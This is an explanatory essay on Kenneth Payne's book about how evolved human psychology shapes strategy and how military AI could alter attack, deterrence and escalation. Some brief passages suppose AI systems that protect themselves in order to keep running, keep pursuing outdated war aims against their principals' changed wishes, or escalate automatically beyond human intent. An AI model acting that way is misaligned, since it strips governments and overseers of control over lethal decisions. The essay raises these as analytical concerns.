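# Kenneth Payne's "Strategy, Evolution, and War": how AI could change strategic decision-making

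## Why does Payne treat strategy as a product of human evolution?

*Strategy, Evolution, and War: From Apes to Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is a book about military decision-making by Kenneth Payne, a political psychologist at King's College London. Payne asks where the human ability to plan violence came from, how far new weapons and ideas have altered it, and what changes once machines make some of the decisions. He defines strategy as "the purposeful use of violence for political ends", a phrase T. Greer quotes from the first page in a Strategy Bridge review of this book and *The Psychology of Strategy*. Payne argues that strategy has always depended on minds that evolved under the threat of war, and that no weapon so far, not even the atomic bomb, has changed those minds.

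The first of the book's three parts covers evolution and the mental habits it produced. The second follows those habits through ancient Greece, the Napoleonic wars and the nuclear age. The last part is about two kinds of artificial intelligence. What Payne calls tactical AI consists of narrow systems that make or support decisions in limited military tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system able to reason flexibly across many kinds of problem.

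Payne came to AI through psychology. In an interview with the Carnegie Council (2021), an ethics institute in New York, he said that both his parents were in the Royal Air Force when he was a child, and that he left a nearly finished doctorate for journalism before returning to academic life. He described coming to AI as "a sort of serendipitous accident" that happened while he was writing about minds and war. He was a senior lecturer at King's College London when the book came out, and the college now lists him as Professor of Strategy.

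Payne's 2018 book builds on two of his earlier works and adds an evolutionary history to support both. In *The Psychology of Strategy*, he studied how the Johnson and Nixon administrations fought in Vietnam. He found officials who exaggerated the stakes, embraced risky and over-optimistic plans, and escalated out of concern for their reputation. In 2016, he and Kareem Ayoub, then a doctoral researcher in AI at Oxford, published "Strategy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence" in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. They reviewed the same psychology and argued that narrow AI would very soon upset existing balances of power, while general AI was a more distant prospect.

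### Only two revolutions

Payne (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the journal *Survival*, recognises only two revolutions in war, though writers on the subject often announce new ones. The first began some 100,000 years ago, when a "cognitive explosion" gave *Homo sapiens* language, rich social life, self-reflection, empathy and the ability to make tools. The second is under way now, as strategy begins to move beyond biological intelligence. Horses, gunpowder, steam and tanks changed how people fought, but they did not change the value of surprise or of concentrating force, and people still made the decisions.

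Payne's count of revolutions depends on how he defines them. Brian Hill, a US Air Force captain who reviewed *Strategy, Evolution, and War* for Air University Press, notes that Payne calls something "revolutionary" only if it changes the psychological foundation of war. By that definition, no weapon is revolutionary, however destructive, as long as a person decides when to use it. So what Payne says about the first revolution is more interesting than how many he counts.

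### From raiding parties to large groups

Payne starts with chimpanzees, whose lineage split from the human lineage about six million years ago. In *Strategy Evolves from Apes to Artificial Intelligence*, a talk at Oxford on 1 November 2016 about the coming book, he said that chimpanzees patrol into a neighbouring group's territory and attack when they have overwhelming numbers, typically about ten to one. When the odds are worse, they retreat silently. In the war at Gombe, in Tanzania, one community destroyed another this way over several years and absorbed the few surviving females. Payne borrows the Harvard primatologist Richard Wrangham's explanation that chimpanzees have to split into small parties to find food, and small parties are easy to attack.

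Later fieldwork suggests that such raids benefit the attackers. In Uganda, the Ngogo chimpanzees killed 21 neighbours and then enlarged their territory by more than 20 per cent, according to Nautilus' *Did a Violent Land Grab Give These Chimps a Leg Up*. The primatologist John Mitani says in Popular Science's *Chimpanzees' brutal battle for territory leads to a baby boom* that 10 to 20 animals often join in a killing after isolating a single victim. Ngogo females had 15 infants in the three years before the expansion and 37 in the three years after. ASU News' *Lethal aggression, territorial expansion in wild chimpanzees lead to more births* (2025) reports that fruit in the group's old core territory held steady or declined slightly, so more food there does not explain the rise. However, this evidence comes from only one community before and after one expansion.

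It is also unsettled whether chimpanzees are the right ape to start from. Payne contrasted them with bonobos, which are equally close relatives of humans and have a peaceful reputation. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (2026) weakens that contrast for aggression in general. But Payne's argument depends more narrowly on lethal raids against neighbouring groups, and the chimpanzee evidence on these has grown. In *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees*, Sandel, He and colleagues (2026) describe how the largest known chimpanzee group split permanently, with deadly fighting between animals that had once lived together.

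Why would an animal insist on ten to one? Payne's answer comes from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who published mathematical laws of combat in 1916. Suppose A fighters meet B fighters of equal skill in a melee where everyone can reach everyone. Each side then loses fighters at a rate proportional to the size of the other:

dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA

It follows that A² − B² stays constant throughout the fight, so strength grows with the square of numbers. A side of twenty fighting ten should finish with about seventeen left (the square root of 400 − 100), and a side of ten fighting one should lose almost no one. If the same twenty and ten fight a series of even duels instead, strength grows only in proportion to numbers. Losses run one for one, and the larger side finishes with ten.

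Payne called this an abstraction, and its main condition is often not met. Johnson and MacKay (2015) recount an attack in which the Lakota leader Crazy Horse surprised a small American force and outnumbered it 25 to 1. But his men had to come up a ravine, where few of them could fight at once and several soldiers could aim at each man who reached the front.

Where the condition holds, though, a bigger group has a large advantage, and Payne uses this to connect ape raids to human society. Among primates, brain size rises with the size of the social group. The Oxford anthropologist Robin Dunbar extended this relationship to humans and estimated a group size of about 150 people. Payne treats this as the size of a hunter-gatherer community that gathers for safety, with daily life in bands of around 50. Many researchers had noticed the correlation, and Payne wanted to explain it by finding a benefit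 large enough to outweigh the difficulty of living with so many others. "My answer is the threat of war", he writes on page 5, in a passage that Greer quotes.

### Was there enough war?

Payne's argument depends on the Pleistocene, the ice-age epoch when humans evolved, having been violent. It ended about 12,000 years ago. At Oxford, Payne relied on figures collected by the researcher Max Roser. One hunter-gatherer community in 1840s California had 1,450 violent deaths per 100,000 people, while the whole world in 2007 had 0.33 battle deaths per 100,000. But foragers of the 1840s are weak evidence about people who lived tens of thousands of years earlier.

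Greer presses this point. Archaeologists find plenty of evidence of war in the Mesolithic, the period after the ice retreated, but much less in the Pleistocene. The anthropologist Douglas Fry listed 70 societies without violent conflict between groups, and in surveys of foraging peoples, 10 to 15 per cent had no experience of war when anthropologists reached them. Greer complains that Payne "mostly ignores these issues".

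Recent scholarship supports Payne more than that suggests, but it does not establish the strong form of his claim. *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* (2025), a cross-cultural study, summarises surveys that find war among mobile foragers, though its scale, frequency and severity vary. It attributes the scholarly disagreement to differing definitions of war, the effects of colonial pacification on the record, and doubt about how representative the Pleistocene finds are. In *Myths About the Evolution of War*, the anthropologist Luke Glowacki finds both sides partly right. He concludes that small-scale war is older than farming, and that cooperation across group boundaries is part of the same inheritance. The second conclusion matters for Payne because, if neighbouring groups also traded and formed alliances, war was one pressure among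 several, and the others may have contributed as much to bigger groups and bigger brains.

Greer's hardest objection concerns free-riding. A fighter who hangs back shares in the victory without the risk, so he should leave more children than the brave, and cowardice should spread. Ants avoid this problem because nestmates are often the offspring of a single queen, but humans die for people who share very few of their genes. Greer finds a partial answer on page 69 of the book, where Payne observes that casualties fall steeply as a group grows, so joining a swarm against one isolated enemy is fairly safe. Lanchester's arithmetic supports this. But standing at the back of the swarm is safer still, and Greer does not accept that Payne's point solves the problem.

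Payne had addressed the question more directly at Oxford. Following Samuel Bowles and Peter Turchin, he argued that war itself solves free-riding, because groups full of shirkers perish and the danger makes members watch one another. As evidence he cited the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. Real people, including actual prisoners, cooperate more than the theory predicts, even with a stranger they will never meet again. But these experiments cannot show that war made people cooperative. The group-level explanation also holds only if shirking groups die out faster than shirkers multiply inside the surviving ones, and Payne did not estimate either rate.

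In *Intergroup aggression in chimpanzees and war in nomadic hunter-gatherers* (2012), Wrangham and Glowacki propose a simpler explanation. They suggest that selection favoured killing neighbours when it was safe to do so, and that humans are by nature as risk-averse in a fight as chimpanzees. In their view, warriors who sacrifice themselves have learned to do so from their culture. This fits the raids and ambushes in Payne's account very well, but it attributes the cooperation of strangers in battle to culture, while Payne wants to explain it through evolution.

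Payne acknowledges on page 70 that some of the anthropological and psychological evidence is speculative, according to Aaron Cross, a US Army major who reviewed the book for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*.

### Reading other minds

Payne became interested in whether chimpanzees are strategists through *Chimpanzee Politics*, Frans de Waal's account of power struggles in a colony at Arnhem in the Netherlands. De Waal thought the animals acted strategically, but by instinct. Payne thinks this underrates chimpanzees, who have some grasp of what others intend, and overrates humans, who also do much of their strategy without reflection. *Chimpanzees make tactical use of high elevation in territorial contexts* (2023) later supported his view of the apes by documenting their use of hills near rival groups.

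Payne thinks the decisive difference is theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. In a 2014 experiment, two chimpanzees sat back to back and each chose a shape. One won if the shapes matched and the other won if they differed. The chimpanzees played very close to the mathematically best strategy and adjusted quickly when the experimenters changed the rewards, while humans did worse. Payne infers that the chimpanzees just followed the rewards, whereas the humans tried to guess what their opponent was thinking, which hurts performance in such a narrow game.

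The habit is also useful outside such games. People who can model other minds can tell whom to trust, which lets them hold together a large group of non-relatives; Cross locates this argument on pages 54 to 65. They can also deceive. Larger numbers give the stronger side an advantage, so a weaker side has to look for surprise, fortification or manoeuvre, most of which depend on guessing what the enemy expects.

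Life in a large group also produces a hunger for esteem. People take an insult to their group as an insult to themselves, and Payne thinks this explains why states fight for honour as well as for territory. Greer cites a memo from the Vietnam book in which an American official estimated that 70 per cent of the reason for escalating was to avoid humiliation. The official divided the rest between keeping South Vietnam out of Chinese hands and helping its people live more freely.

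### Shortcuts for dangerous decisions

Early humans had to judge threats quickly and with little information. Payne thinks they came to rely on heuristics, mental shortcuts that are quick and usually good enough, and that modern leaders use the same ones. Greer lists those that matter most for war. Optimism bias leads people to overrate their chances in a risky venture. The illusion of control makes them believe they can steer events that are largely beyond them. The fundamental attribution error leads them to explain other people's conduct by character and overlook their situation, so a rival who arms out of fear looks aggressive.

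Emotion also affects judgment. Anger, for instance, makes people more certain of what they already believe. Shaffer (2019), reviewing *Strategy, Evolution, and War* for *Joint Force Quarterly*, reports Payne's view that emotion shapes strategies which people justify afterwards. Payne does not regard all this as mere error, since shortcuts make deciding easier. In the *Survival* article, he adds that people often discover what they want from a war, and how badly they want it, only after the fighting starts.

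Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, gets the most original treatment. Offer people a certain £50 or a coin toss for £100, and most take the £50. Make it a certain loss of £50 or a coin toss between losing £100 and losing nothing, and many will gamble. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built this pattern into what they called prospect theory. Payne (2016), in *On the psychology of defence*, uses it to explain a famous claim by Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*, that defence is stronger than attack. Defenders are trying to avoid a loss, so they will gamble. Attackers grow cautious once they have something to keep. The evolutionary reason is that in a marginal environment losing what you had could kill you, while a missed gain usually would not. (A machine without this bias would remove one of the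 defender's advantages, as Payne goes on to argue.)

He acknowledged that attack often beats defence in real campaigns, that terrain and technology confuse the comparison, and that sometimes nobody can say which side is defending. Other readers of Clausewitz interpret his view of defence without using psychology. *Righteous Resistance* (2025) finds that Clausewitz's arguments make the merits of defence depend largely on the defender's political circumstances, and that he never proves defence inherently stronger. Prospect theory may well explain why some defenders fight so hard, but it is one of several possible explanations of what Clausewitz meant.

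Greer also questions the whole list because most of the laboratory evidence comes from Western subjects, and psychologists have found that biases differ between cultures. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues report that optimism bias, on which Payne relies heavily, takes different forms in East Asian and Western populations. Greer therefore asks whether Payne has described the psychology of strategy or only of Western strategy. A bias that varies between cultures may come from upbringing rather than evolution, in which case it is poor evidence for an evolved and universal strategic mind. Payne admits on page 159 that there are "difficulties" that "stymie our ability to robustly establish" how psychology shapes strategy.

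### Hoplites, writing and Clausewitz

In the second part of the book, Payne asks whether this evolved psychology still holds once culture develops. At Oxford he said that it "kind of does". The first difficulty is with Lanchester's simple rule that the larger force wins, because technology makes that rule unreliable.

Payne's Greek example is the hoplites, infantrymen with spears, shields and body armour who fought in close formation. In his account, the formation forced men to fight one against one, so the larger army lost its disproportionate advantage. Cross also finds, on page 106, that society and equipment shaped each other.

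The Greeks also matter to Payne because they studied war in writing. Writing let people store part of their thinking outside their heads, examine it and pass it on, and he calls it a first example of artificial intelligence. His reviewers differ somewhat on how much he thinks it changed strategy. Cross lists among the book's themes that writing is the most strategically revolutionary development, and Shaffer reads Payne as saying that it altered the psychological basis of strategy. According to Hill's summary, writing came close to a revolution but did not change evolved psychology. Hill's reading fits better with a theory that allows only two revolutions, though the example shows how hard it is to distinguish extending a mind from changing it.

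Payne uses Clausewitz to support his case that psychology matters in strategy. Enlightenment thinkers had hoped for a science of war, but Clausewitz stressed chance, passion and the commander's ability to decide well on bad information. Payne called him a "proto-psychologist" in the Carnegie Council interview. The Napoleonic wars also show the power of ideas, since new thinking about how to raise and use armies made the French so formidable.

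Cross judges this part the weakest in the book and says Payne admits as much. Payne uses three Western episodes to represent thousands of years of history, and a case from elsewhere would have tested whether war, society and technology interact in the same way under other traditions. The objection is fair, and it adds to Greer's. Both the laboratory subjects and the historical cases come largely from one part of the world, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a human universal than it looks.

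### Why the bomb does not count

Nuclear weapons are the other obvious candidate for a revolution in strategy. Bernard Brodie, an American strategist, reportedly said on hearing of the atomic bomb that everything he had written was obsolete. The political scientist Robert Jervis later made the most careful case that nuclear weapons were revolutionary, which Payne sets out in the *Survival* article. Conventional defences work largely by denial, stopping the attacker from getting what he wants, while nuclear weapons work by threatening punishment. Once both superpowers had arsenals able to survive a first strike, the loser of even a small war could annihilate the winner, and nobody could know beforehand that a limited war would stay limited. Jervis thought this situation was unprecedented, and that it made war between nuclear powers very unlikely and required wholly new ideas about statecraft.

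Payne replies that punishment and denial both existed before 1945 and continued afterward. States practiced denial by hardening and hiding their missiles. Strategists such as Herman Kahn still sought escalation dominance, the ability to raise a conflict to a level that the opponent cannot or will not match. Above all, the people making the decisions had the same minds as before. According to Hill, Payne thinks the bomb simply accentuated existing biases such as loss aversion.

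Payne's test case is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet missiles on the island. In the decade before, theorists had tried to make nuclear strategy rational by using game theory, the mathematics of choice between opponents. Nikita Khrushchev failed to anticipate the American response. John F. Kennedy was deliberate and calculating, but the tapes of his advisers' meetings record emotional, frightened men working out what to do as they went, and little that resembles the models. Kennedy and Khrushchev each had to work out what the other wanted and feared, which again required theory of mind, as Cross notes, citing page 157. Historians have since moved closer to this picture. According to Marine Corps University's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, earlier accounts saw an American victory, while recent ones tend to treat the outcome as a lucky draw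 and a near-catastrophe.

The crisis is weaker evidence against Jervis than Payne needs. Jervis was a leading theorist of misperception, and Payne acknowledges that in Jervis's account the uncertainty of human decisions is part of what makes nuclear deterrence work. Payne also grants that the bomb limited provocations above a certain, hazily defined level. They therefore agree about the human minds involved and largely about the bomb's effects. They disagree about whether a revolution in strategy is a change in what states dare to do, as Jervis holds, or a change in what makes the decisions, as Payne does. Jervis is right in the ordinary sense of the word, because a weapon that makes war between great powers nearly unthinkable has transformed strategy whoever controls it. Payne is still right on the narrower point that the bomb brought no new kind of strategist, and his case that AI will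 be revolutionary rests on the claim that machines will bring one.

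## How would machine decision-makers change attack, escalation and deterrence?

Payne expects tactical AI and AGI to affect strategy differently. Tactical AI follows the same strategic logic as its users and mainly works faster, while AGI would reason in ways people find foreign. According to Cross, Payne still expects tactical AI to transform strategy, because it is a tool for making decisions rather than a weapon (page 192). Some tactical AI already existed in 2018. In the *Survival* article, Payne mentions guidance systems that act alone within limits people set beforehand, and an AI system that could outfly an experienced pilot in simulated air combat.

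Cross finds three reasons in the book to think that AGI would differ from people (pages 195 and 201 to 204). It would have no survival instinct, because it did not evolve under the threat of death. It would not need to live in a group, so it would lack the social habits that group life gave people. As a result, it would look for the best possible solution, whereas people "satisfice", or settle for one that is good enough.

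These reasons are weaker than they look. A machine that has to keep running to finish its task has a reason to protect itself, with or without an instinct. If it fights alongside allies, it has a reason to care whether they trust it. Payne also grants in *Survival* that machines can use artificial heuristics, which would bring them closer to "good enough". A more modest claim survives, which is that a machine may share some human habits but nobody can assume which ones. (Large language models fit neither of Payne's categories neatly, since they reason about many subjects but learned to do so from human writing.)

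Payne describes an "oracle" that falls between the two kinds and advises leaders on strategy without deciding for them. He expects it to avoid groupthink and excessive optimism but to have considerable shortcomings for a long time.

### How much does better AI matter?

Payne argues that a small gap in quality between the best algorithm and the rest may decide battles, because slightly faster or more accurate decisions can lead to dominance. He contrasts this with nuclear weapons, where even North Korea's rough arsenal can deter a state with a far more sophisticated one.

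Lanchester's square law, which Payne applied to ape raids, helps to show when he is right. In the version that includes quality, a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. Suppose two sides have 1,000 drones each, and one side's drones are 10 per cent more effective. If they fight to the finish, the better side wins with about 300 drones left. So a small edge decides an even fight, but the other side could have cancelled it by bringing 5 per cent more drones.

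In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argue that numbers can outweigh large gaps in quality. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes their example of 300 superb autonomous fighters, each able to destroy nine opponents for every loss, against 950 cheap ones. Multiplying quality by the square of numbers gives the superb force a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the cheap force 950² = 902,500, so the cheap force wins. The RAND team estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter, so a robotic force three times the size of a J-20 force would cost less than two-thirds as much.

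However, this example is about aircraft, and Payne was writing about algorithms. A country can copy a good algorithm into every aircraft it builds, so it does not have to choose between quality and numbers in the same way. Payne also said that the better AI would win "other things being equal", but in a real war they rarely are. A country with more factories may beat one with better software.

Payne expected technical barriers to favour advanced industrial societies such as the United States, Europe and perhaps China. RAND's *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) suggests that military AI could instead speed up proliferation and empower non-state groups.

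Governments also struggle to judge whose AI is better before a war starts. They can count an enemy's tanks from satellite pictures, but they cannot judge the quality of its software that way. Payne thinks this leaves room for brinkmanship and miscalculation. If both sides believe they have the better AI, at least one is wrong, and they may only find out by fighting. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, that the United States could make a leap in processing the intelligence it already collects without its rivals noticing, whereas they would certainly notice if it filled the ocean with sensors. Payne's argument here is one of his stronger ones because it does not depend on assumptions about how machines think.

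### Would machines attack more readily?

Payne expects AI to lower the risk to a country's own soldiers, which would make it easier for governments that fear casualties to use force. He calls the net effect unclear, because such governments might start wars they would once have avoided but might also deter small aggressions that nobody used to think worth a response. Allies without advanced AI would still face the old risks, and Payne thinks they could end up as client states that contribute little besides legitimacy.

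Payne is more confident that AI would favour the attacker. One reason is speed. The attacker chooses when to start, and with mature AI that head start might be enough to overwhelm a defence. The other is that machines need not share human loss aversion, which makes people fight harder for what they already have.

A simple example, which is not Payne's, shows how this second reason would affect deterrence. Two sides dispute a territory worth 100, and each has a 50% chance of winning a war over it. Losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains, which is the median Tversky and Kahneman (1992) estimated in *Advances in Prospect Theory* from 25 graduate students choosing between gambles for money.

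For a human attacker, the territory is a possible gain and the cost of fighting is a loss. The attacker fights only if half of 100 is more than 2.25 times the expected cost, which means the cost must be below about 22. A human defender who gives up suffers a certain loss of 100, which feels like 225, while fighting brings an even chance of that loss, which feels like 112.5, plus 2.25 times the cost. The defender therefore fights if the cost is below 50. A machine that weighs gains and losses equally fights if the cost is below 50, whether it is attacking or defending.

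| Who decides | Fights if the expected cost is below |
|---|---|
| Human attacker | about 22 |
| Human defender | 50 |
| Loss-neutral machine, attacking or defending | 50 |

Costs between 22 and 50 therefore deter the human attacker but not the machine. A country that could keep the peace by threatening to inflict a cost of 25 would have to threaten twice as much. The defender's limit stays where it was, so the whole change comes from the attacker's lost caution. (Tversky and Kahneman's subjects also tended to gamble when they faced a likely loss. That would push the human defender's limit somewhat above 50 and help Payne's case a little.)

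The size of the effect is less certain than the arithmetic makes it seem. Healthcare Economist (2024), an economics blog, lists later reviews with lower estimates of loss aversion, including a review of 17 studies of gambles that put it at 1.31. At that value, the human attacker's limit rises to about 38, and the range in which only the machine attacks shrinks by more than half. Students choosing between sums of money also face a very different decision from a cabinet deciding on war.

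More importantly, the example assumes that the machine decides whether to attack, or that a leader follows its advice. Tactical AI leaves that decision to humans, and a president who sends drones is as loss-averse as one who sends infantry. But tactical AI can reduce the losses expected from an attack. If drones cut them from 30 to 15, the human attacks too. Payne's argument about usable force therefore leads to the same danger even when a human decides, and it could apply much sooner.

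A lack of emotion could also restrain a machine. It need not have the fear of humiliation that helped drive American escalation in Vietnam. Payne accepts that an AI indifferent to prestige might not respond to a provocation as people would. People also gamble more when they are losing, so they may continue a failing war in the hope of recovering their losses. A machine that weighed losses and gains equally might start more wars than a human leader and also abandon more of them.

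Speed is a weaker reason to expect an attacker's advantage because, as Payne acknowledges, defenders can have fast machines too. *Swords and Shields*, in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, reports that armed forces have so far typically used autonomous weapons for tactical defence. It argues that the net effect on the balance between attack and defence depends on factors such as how reliable a system is and how important its task is.

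Ukraine uses AI for both attack and defence. Defense One (2026), a US news site, reports a Ukrainian manufacturer's claim that its TFL-1 system makes a drone four times more likely to hit its target. Ukraine and its partners are also combining sensors and AI to detect and identify Russian drones faster. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026), Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, describes the result as a phase of the war defined less by territorial gains than by technological competition. This would be surprising if AI already gave attackers a decisive advantage. But Payne was writing about mature AI, and we cannot determine its effects from the war in Ukraine.

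AI may also help people hide. Burdette and his colleagues imagine "fog of war machines", which would coordinate decoys, false radio traffic and troop movements to confuse an enemy's sensors. They add that combining data from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, so more computing power does not guarantee an answer in time. This limit applies to the hardest cases, and a good approximation may often be enough, but it is still a reason to doubt that faster machines will see everything. Deception helps defenders protect their forces and attackers achieve surprise.

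*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is useful to ask which side AI favours, because the "balance" can refer to how likely attacks are, how much damage they do or how difficult they are, and because policymakers should try to strengthen defence whatever the answer. Payne's argument has the same ambiguity. Speed affects whether an attack succeeds, while loss aversion affects whether anyone launches it, and AI could change one without changing the other.

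### Could small nuclear arsenals still deter?

Nuclear weapons favour the defender as long as enough survive a first strike to allow retaliation. Payne argues that AI makes a successful first strike more likely against countries with limited arsenals, and perhaps against better-armed ones. His example is a shoal of underwater robots placed around ocean bottlenecks. They could make it harder for submarines to hide by detecting tiny distortions in the earth's magnetic field.

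Fear of such a strike would be dangerous even if no strike ever came. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how nuclear powers that expect to lose their weapons would move towards hair-trigger alert and have to take more ambiguous warnings seriously.

Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that AI will end nuclear deterrence. An attacker would need to find every submarine, mobile launcher and silo and destroy them at almost the same moment, without having rehearsed against the real targets. One surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. The defender can cover roads with netting, build decoy launchers or play recordings of submarines underwater, none of which requires AI as good as the attacker's.

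Their history of submarine tracking gives Payne some support. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at following Soviet submarines, partly because the submarines had to pass through the narrow gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. But its tracking was never good enough to make a fully disarming strike possible.

Most of this argument concerns large arsenals such as Russia's and China's. Payne's claim is stronger for small arsenals, because an attacker has fewer weapons to find and the defender has fewer to spare. But Winter-Levy says that even for an arsenal as small as North Korea's, a missile defence that might stop its long-range missiles could cost the United States around $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

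The countermeasures have their own risks. Mobile launchers that drive faster have more accidents. A government that fears losing contact with its forces may let junior commanders launch, which protects its ability to retaliate but makes an unauthorised or mistaken launch more likely. So the world could become more dangerous even if deterrence survives.

The remaining disagreement is largely about pace. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale argues that a large lead in AI could undermine mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither side can strike first without suffering devastating retaliation. Lalwani agrees that very rapid AI progress could change the calculation. If one country's AI improves faster than its rivals can disperse, harden or hide their weapons, a first strike may look possible for a time. Winter-Levy expects politics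 and bureaucracy to slow the attacker too, since a president would have to risk the country on a system never tested in war.

### Escalation at machine speed

Payne worries that automated responses to fast-moving threats could start a war that nobody intended, especially if the machines can also escalate automatically. He compares this with trading algorithms that have caused drastic swings in financial markets. Each side has a reason to automate because the slower side may lose. The two sides' systems then react to each other, and the conflict may have changed completely before anyone can intervene. Keeping a person involved in each decision would prevent this, but would sacrifice the speed that made the system attractive.

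The nuclear taboo, the strong norm against using nuclear weapons since 1945, marks a line that everyone can recognise. AI has uses at every level of violence, from the most minor to the thermonuclear, so its use marks no similarly obvious place to stop escalating. Payne thinks a country with AI could achieve escalation dominance over a conventionally armed opponent at any level. Between two countries that both have AI, he says, "the calculus is unclear".

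Automation could also slow a crisis down. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop Again*, cite scholars who think AI could give earlier and more accurate warning of a nuclear attack, which would leave leaders more time to think. A government could reasonably want AI in its warning systems but not in its launch systems.

Schwartz and Horowitz studied whether automation makes nuclear threats more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal. But a computer would carry it out regardless of the consequences unless someone programmed it to take them into account, so a leader who hands over the launch decision may be more convincing. In three studies, one of British members of parliament and two of the British public, they asked participants to imagine a future Russian invasion of Estonia and varied the threats Russia made to keep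 NATO from helping. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible and effective than vague ones. All three studies also found some, though inconsistent, evidence that automated threats worked better than those that left the decision to people.

Payne treats machine resolve mainly as a danger. It is dangerous, but the findings suggest it could also strengthen deterrence, at least in the minds of the people it is aimed at. It could equally help an aggressor, as Russia was in this scenario. In the public samples, support for military spending was higher after automated threats than after vague ones. People in these samples also thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, but the members of parliament did not. All of them were responding to an imagined machine, and real ones may behave differently. In the simulated crises between language models that Payne ran for *AI Arms and Influence*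 (2026), nuclear threats rarely deterred.

The Soviet Union came close to building such a machine. Its Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, used radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it then found no working link to the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker, who made the final decision.

### Whose goals would the machine pursue?

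Anyone who acts through others faces the principal–agent problem, the risk that whoever or whatever acts for you will not do what you want. Governments have always faced it with their generals. Payne thinks AI makes it worse because machines decide so quickly and reason so differently from people.

Another difficulty is that people's goals change during a war. Suppose a government orders an AI system to recover a lost province. After a week of heavy casualties, the public would accept half the province, but a system that follows its original orders keeps fighting for the rest. Payne asks whether it should act on what people wanted at the beginning, what they want now or what it predicts they will want later. Each answer could lead it to different targets. He adds that real wars stay limited partly because the people fighting them have limited aims, and that a machine that misjudges those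 aims may not keep to the limits.

Hill, drawing on the book, says that in the time one country takes to adjust its AI's goals, the opposing AI could observe and decide thousands or millions of times. This probably overstates the harm from the delay. Extra rounds help only if there is new information or something ready to act, and a land-based missile still needs up to half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia. In a cyberattack, where the action is almost as fast as the decision, a delay could do much more harm.

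Armies already have a partial answer in mission command, in which senior leaders set the aim and local units decide how to achieve it. Burdette and his colleagues expect it to survive AI, because front-line units and headquarters will still each know things the other does not. But mission command relies on subordinates working out what their commander would want in situations their orders do not cover. That takes theory of mind, and Payne doubts that machines will understand human wishes that well.

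Payne's own remedy is to combine human and machine minds. Shaffer says a human–AI hybrid would supply the human motivations and heuristics that a machine lacks. Cross calls the idea speculative, but notes that such a hybrid would still have an evolved consciousness and so remain subject to human psychology (page 221). The hybrid does address the problem of changing goals, because if people discover their aims through fear, anger and exhaustion during a war, a system that includes a person has access to those feelings as they develop.

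A hybrid of human and machine would also bring back the human biases that made an unemotional adviser attractive. A person slows the system down, so a country whose rival uses machines alone would be under pressure to remove people from its own. The person in the hybrid would be a particular soldier or official, whose wishes may differ from those of the government or the public.

Having a human involved also does not guarantee human judgement. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that leaders under stress can be prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over their own. Commanders may end up choosing from options that an algorithm has written. Payne's hybrid therefore looks most useful for decisions that allow time for argument, such as whether to start or widen a war. It offers much less in missile defence or a fast cyberattack,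 where the pressure to automate is greatest.

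## How was the book received, and where does it stand in security studies?

Most reviews of *Strategy, Evolution, and War* appeared in American military periodicals, and they were favourable. Cross calls it a "must-read for any strategist". Hill recommends it as a short introduction, though he thinks readers who already know history or AI will want more depth. Shaffer finds valuable ideas in it but warns that it will disappoint anyone who wants empirical research or detailed science.

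Academic journals seem to have paid the book less attention. Thompson (2018) reviewed Payne's Vietnam book, *The Psychology of Strategy*, in the *British Journal for Military History*, but comparable reviews of *Strategy, Evolution, and War* are hard to find. An officer who reviews a book for other officers mainly asks whether it helps them think about war. A primatologist or a computer scientist would probably have questioned the evidence more closely. The primatologist Richard Wrangham praised the book, but in an endorsement for its publisher, Georgetown University Press, and Payne relies on Wrangham's work.

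### Can anyone test the theory?

In The Strategy Bridge, Greer mainly complains that Payne offers no hypotheses or models. Payne thinks rationalist models of international relations, which assume that states consistently weigh costs and benefits, are fundamentally flawed, but he does not say what should replace them. He also connects laboratory findings to wartime decisions without showing strategists how to use them. In *Psychology Makes the Strategist*, a post on his blog The Scholar's Stage, Greer calls himself "extremely sympathetic" to Payne's approach but adds that Payne's two books "prove precious little", as Payne admits.

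The complaint is fair, because Payne's list of biases is long enough to explain almost any decision afterwards. Excessive optimism can explain a leader's decision to attack, and fear of losses can explain a decision to hold back. Unless the theory predicts which bias will prevail, neither decision counts against it.

Payne's claims about AI are easier to test than his claims about human evolution, because researchers can give people and AI systems the same simulated crisis and compare their decisions. If the AI systems, like people, fought harder to keep territory than to take it, that would count against his argument that AI would approach strategy differently from humans.

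Payne's rejection of rationalist models also fits poorly with his forecast. Those models describe people badly because people have biases, but they might describe an unbiased machine rather well, as they did the chimpanzees in the matching game. The models could therefore become more useful as machines make more of the decisions, unless the machines also rely on shortcuts.

Greer thinks the book's value lies in the research it could start. He asks, for example, why Greek norms of honour shaped the first ten years of the war between Athens and Sparta but had so little influence later. He also wonders whether people have a "folk" theory of strategy. People talk about a government as if it were one angry person, and metaphors like that may affect how leaders understand a war.

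### How much do the weaknesses matter?

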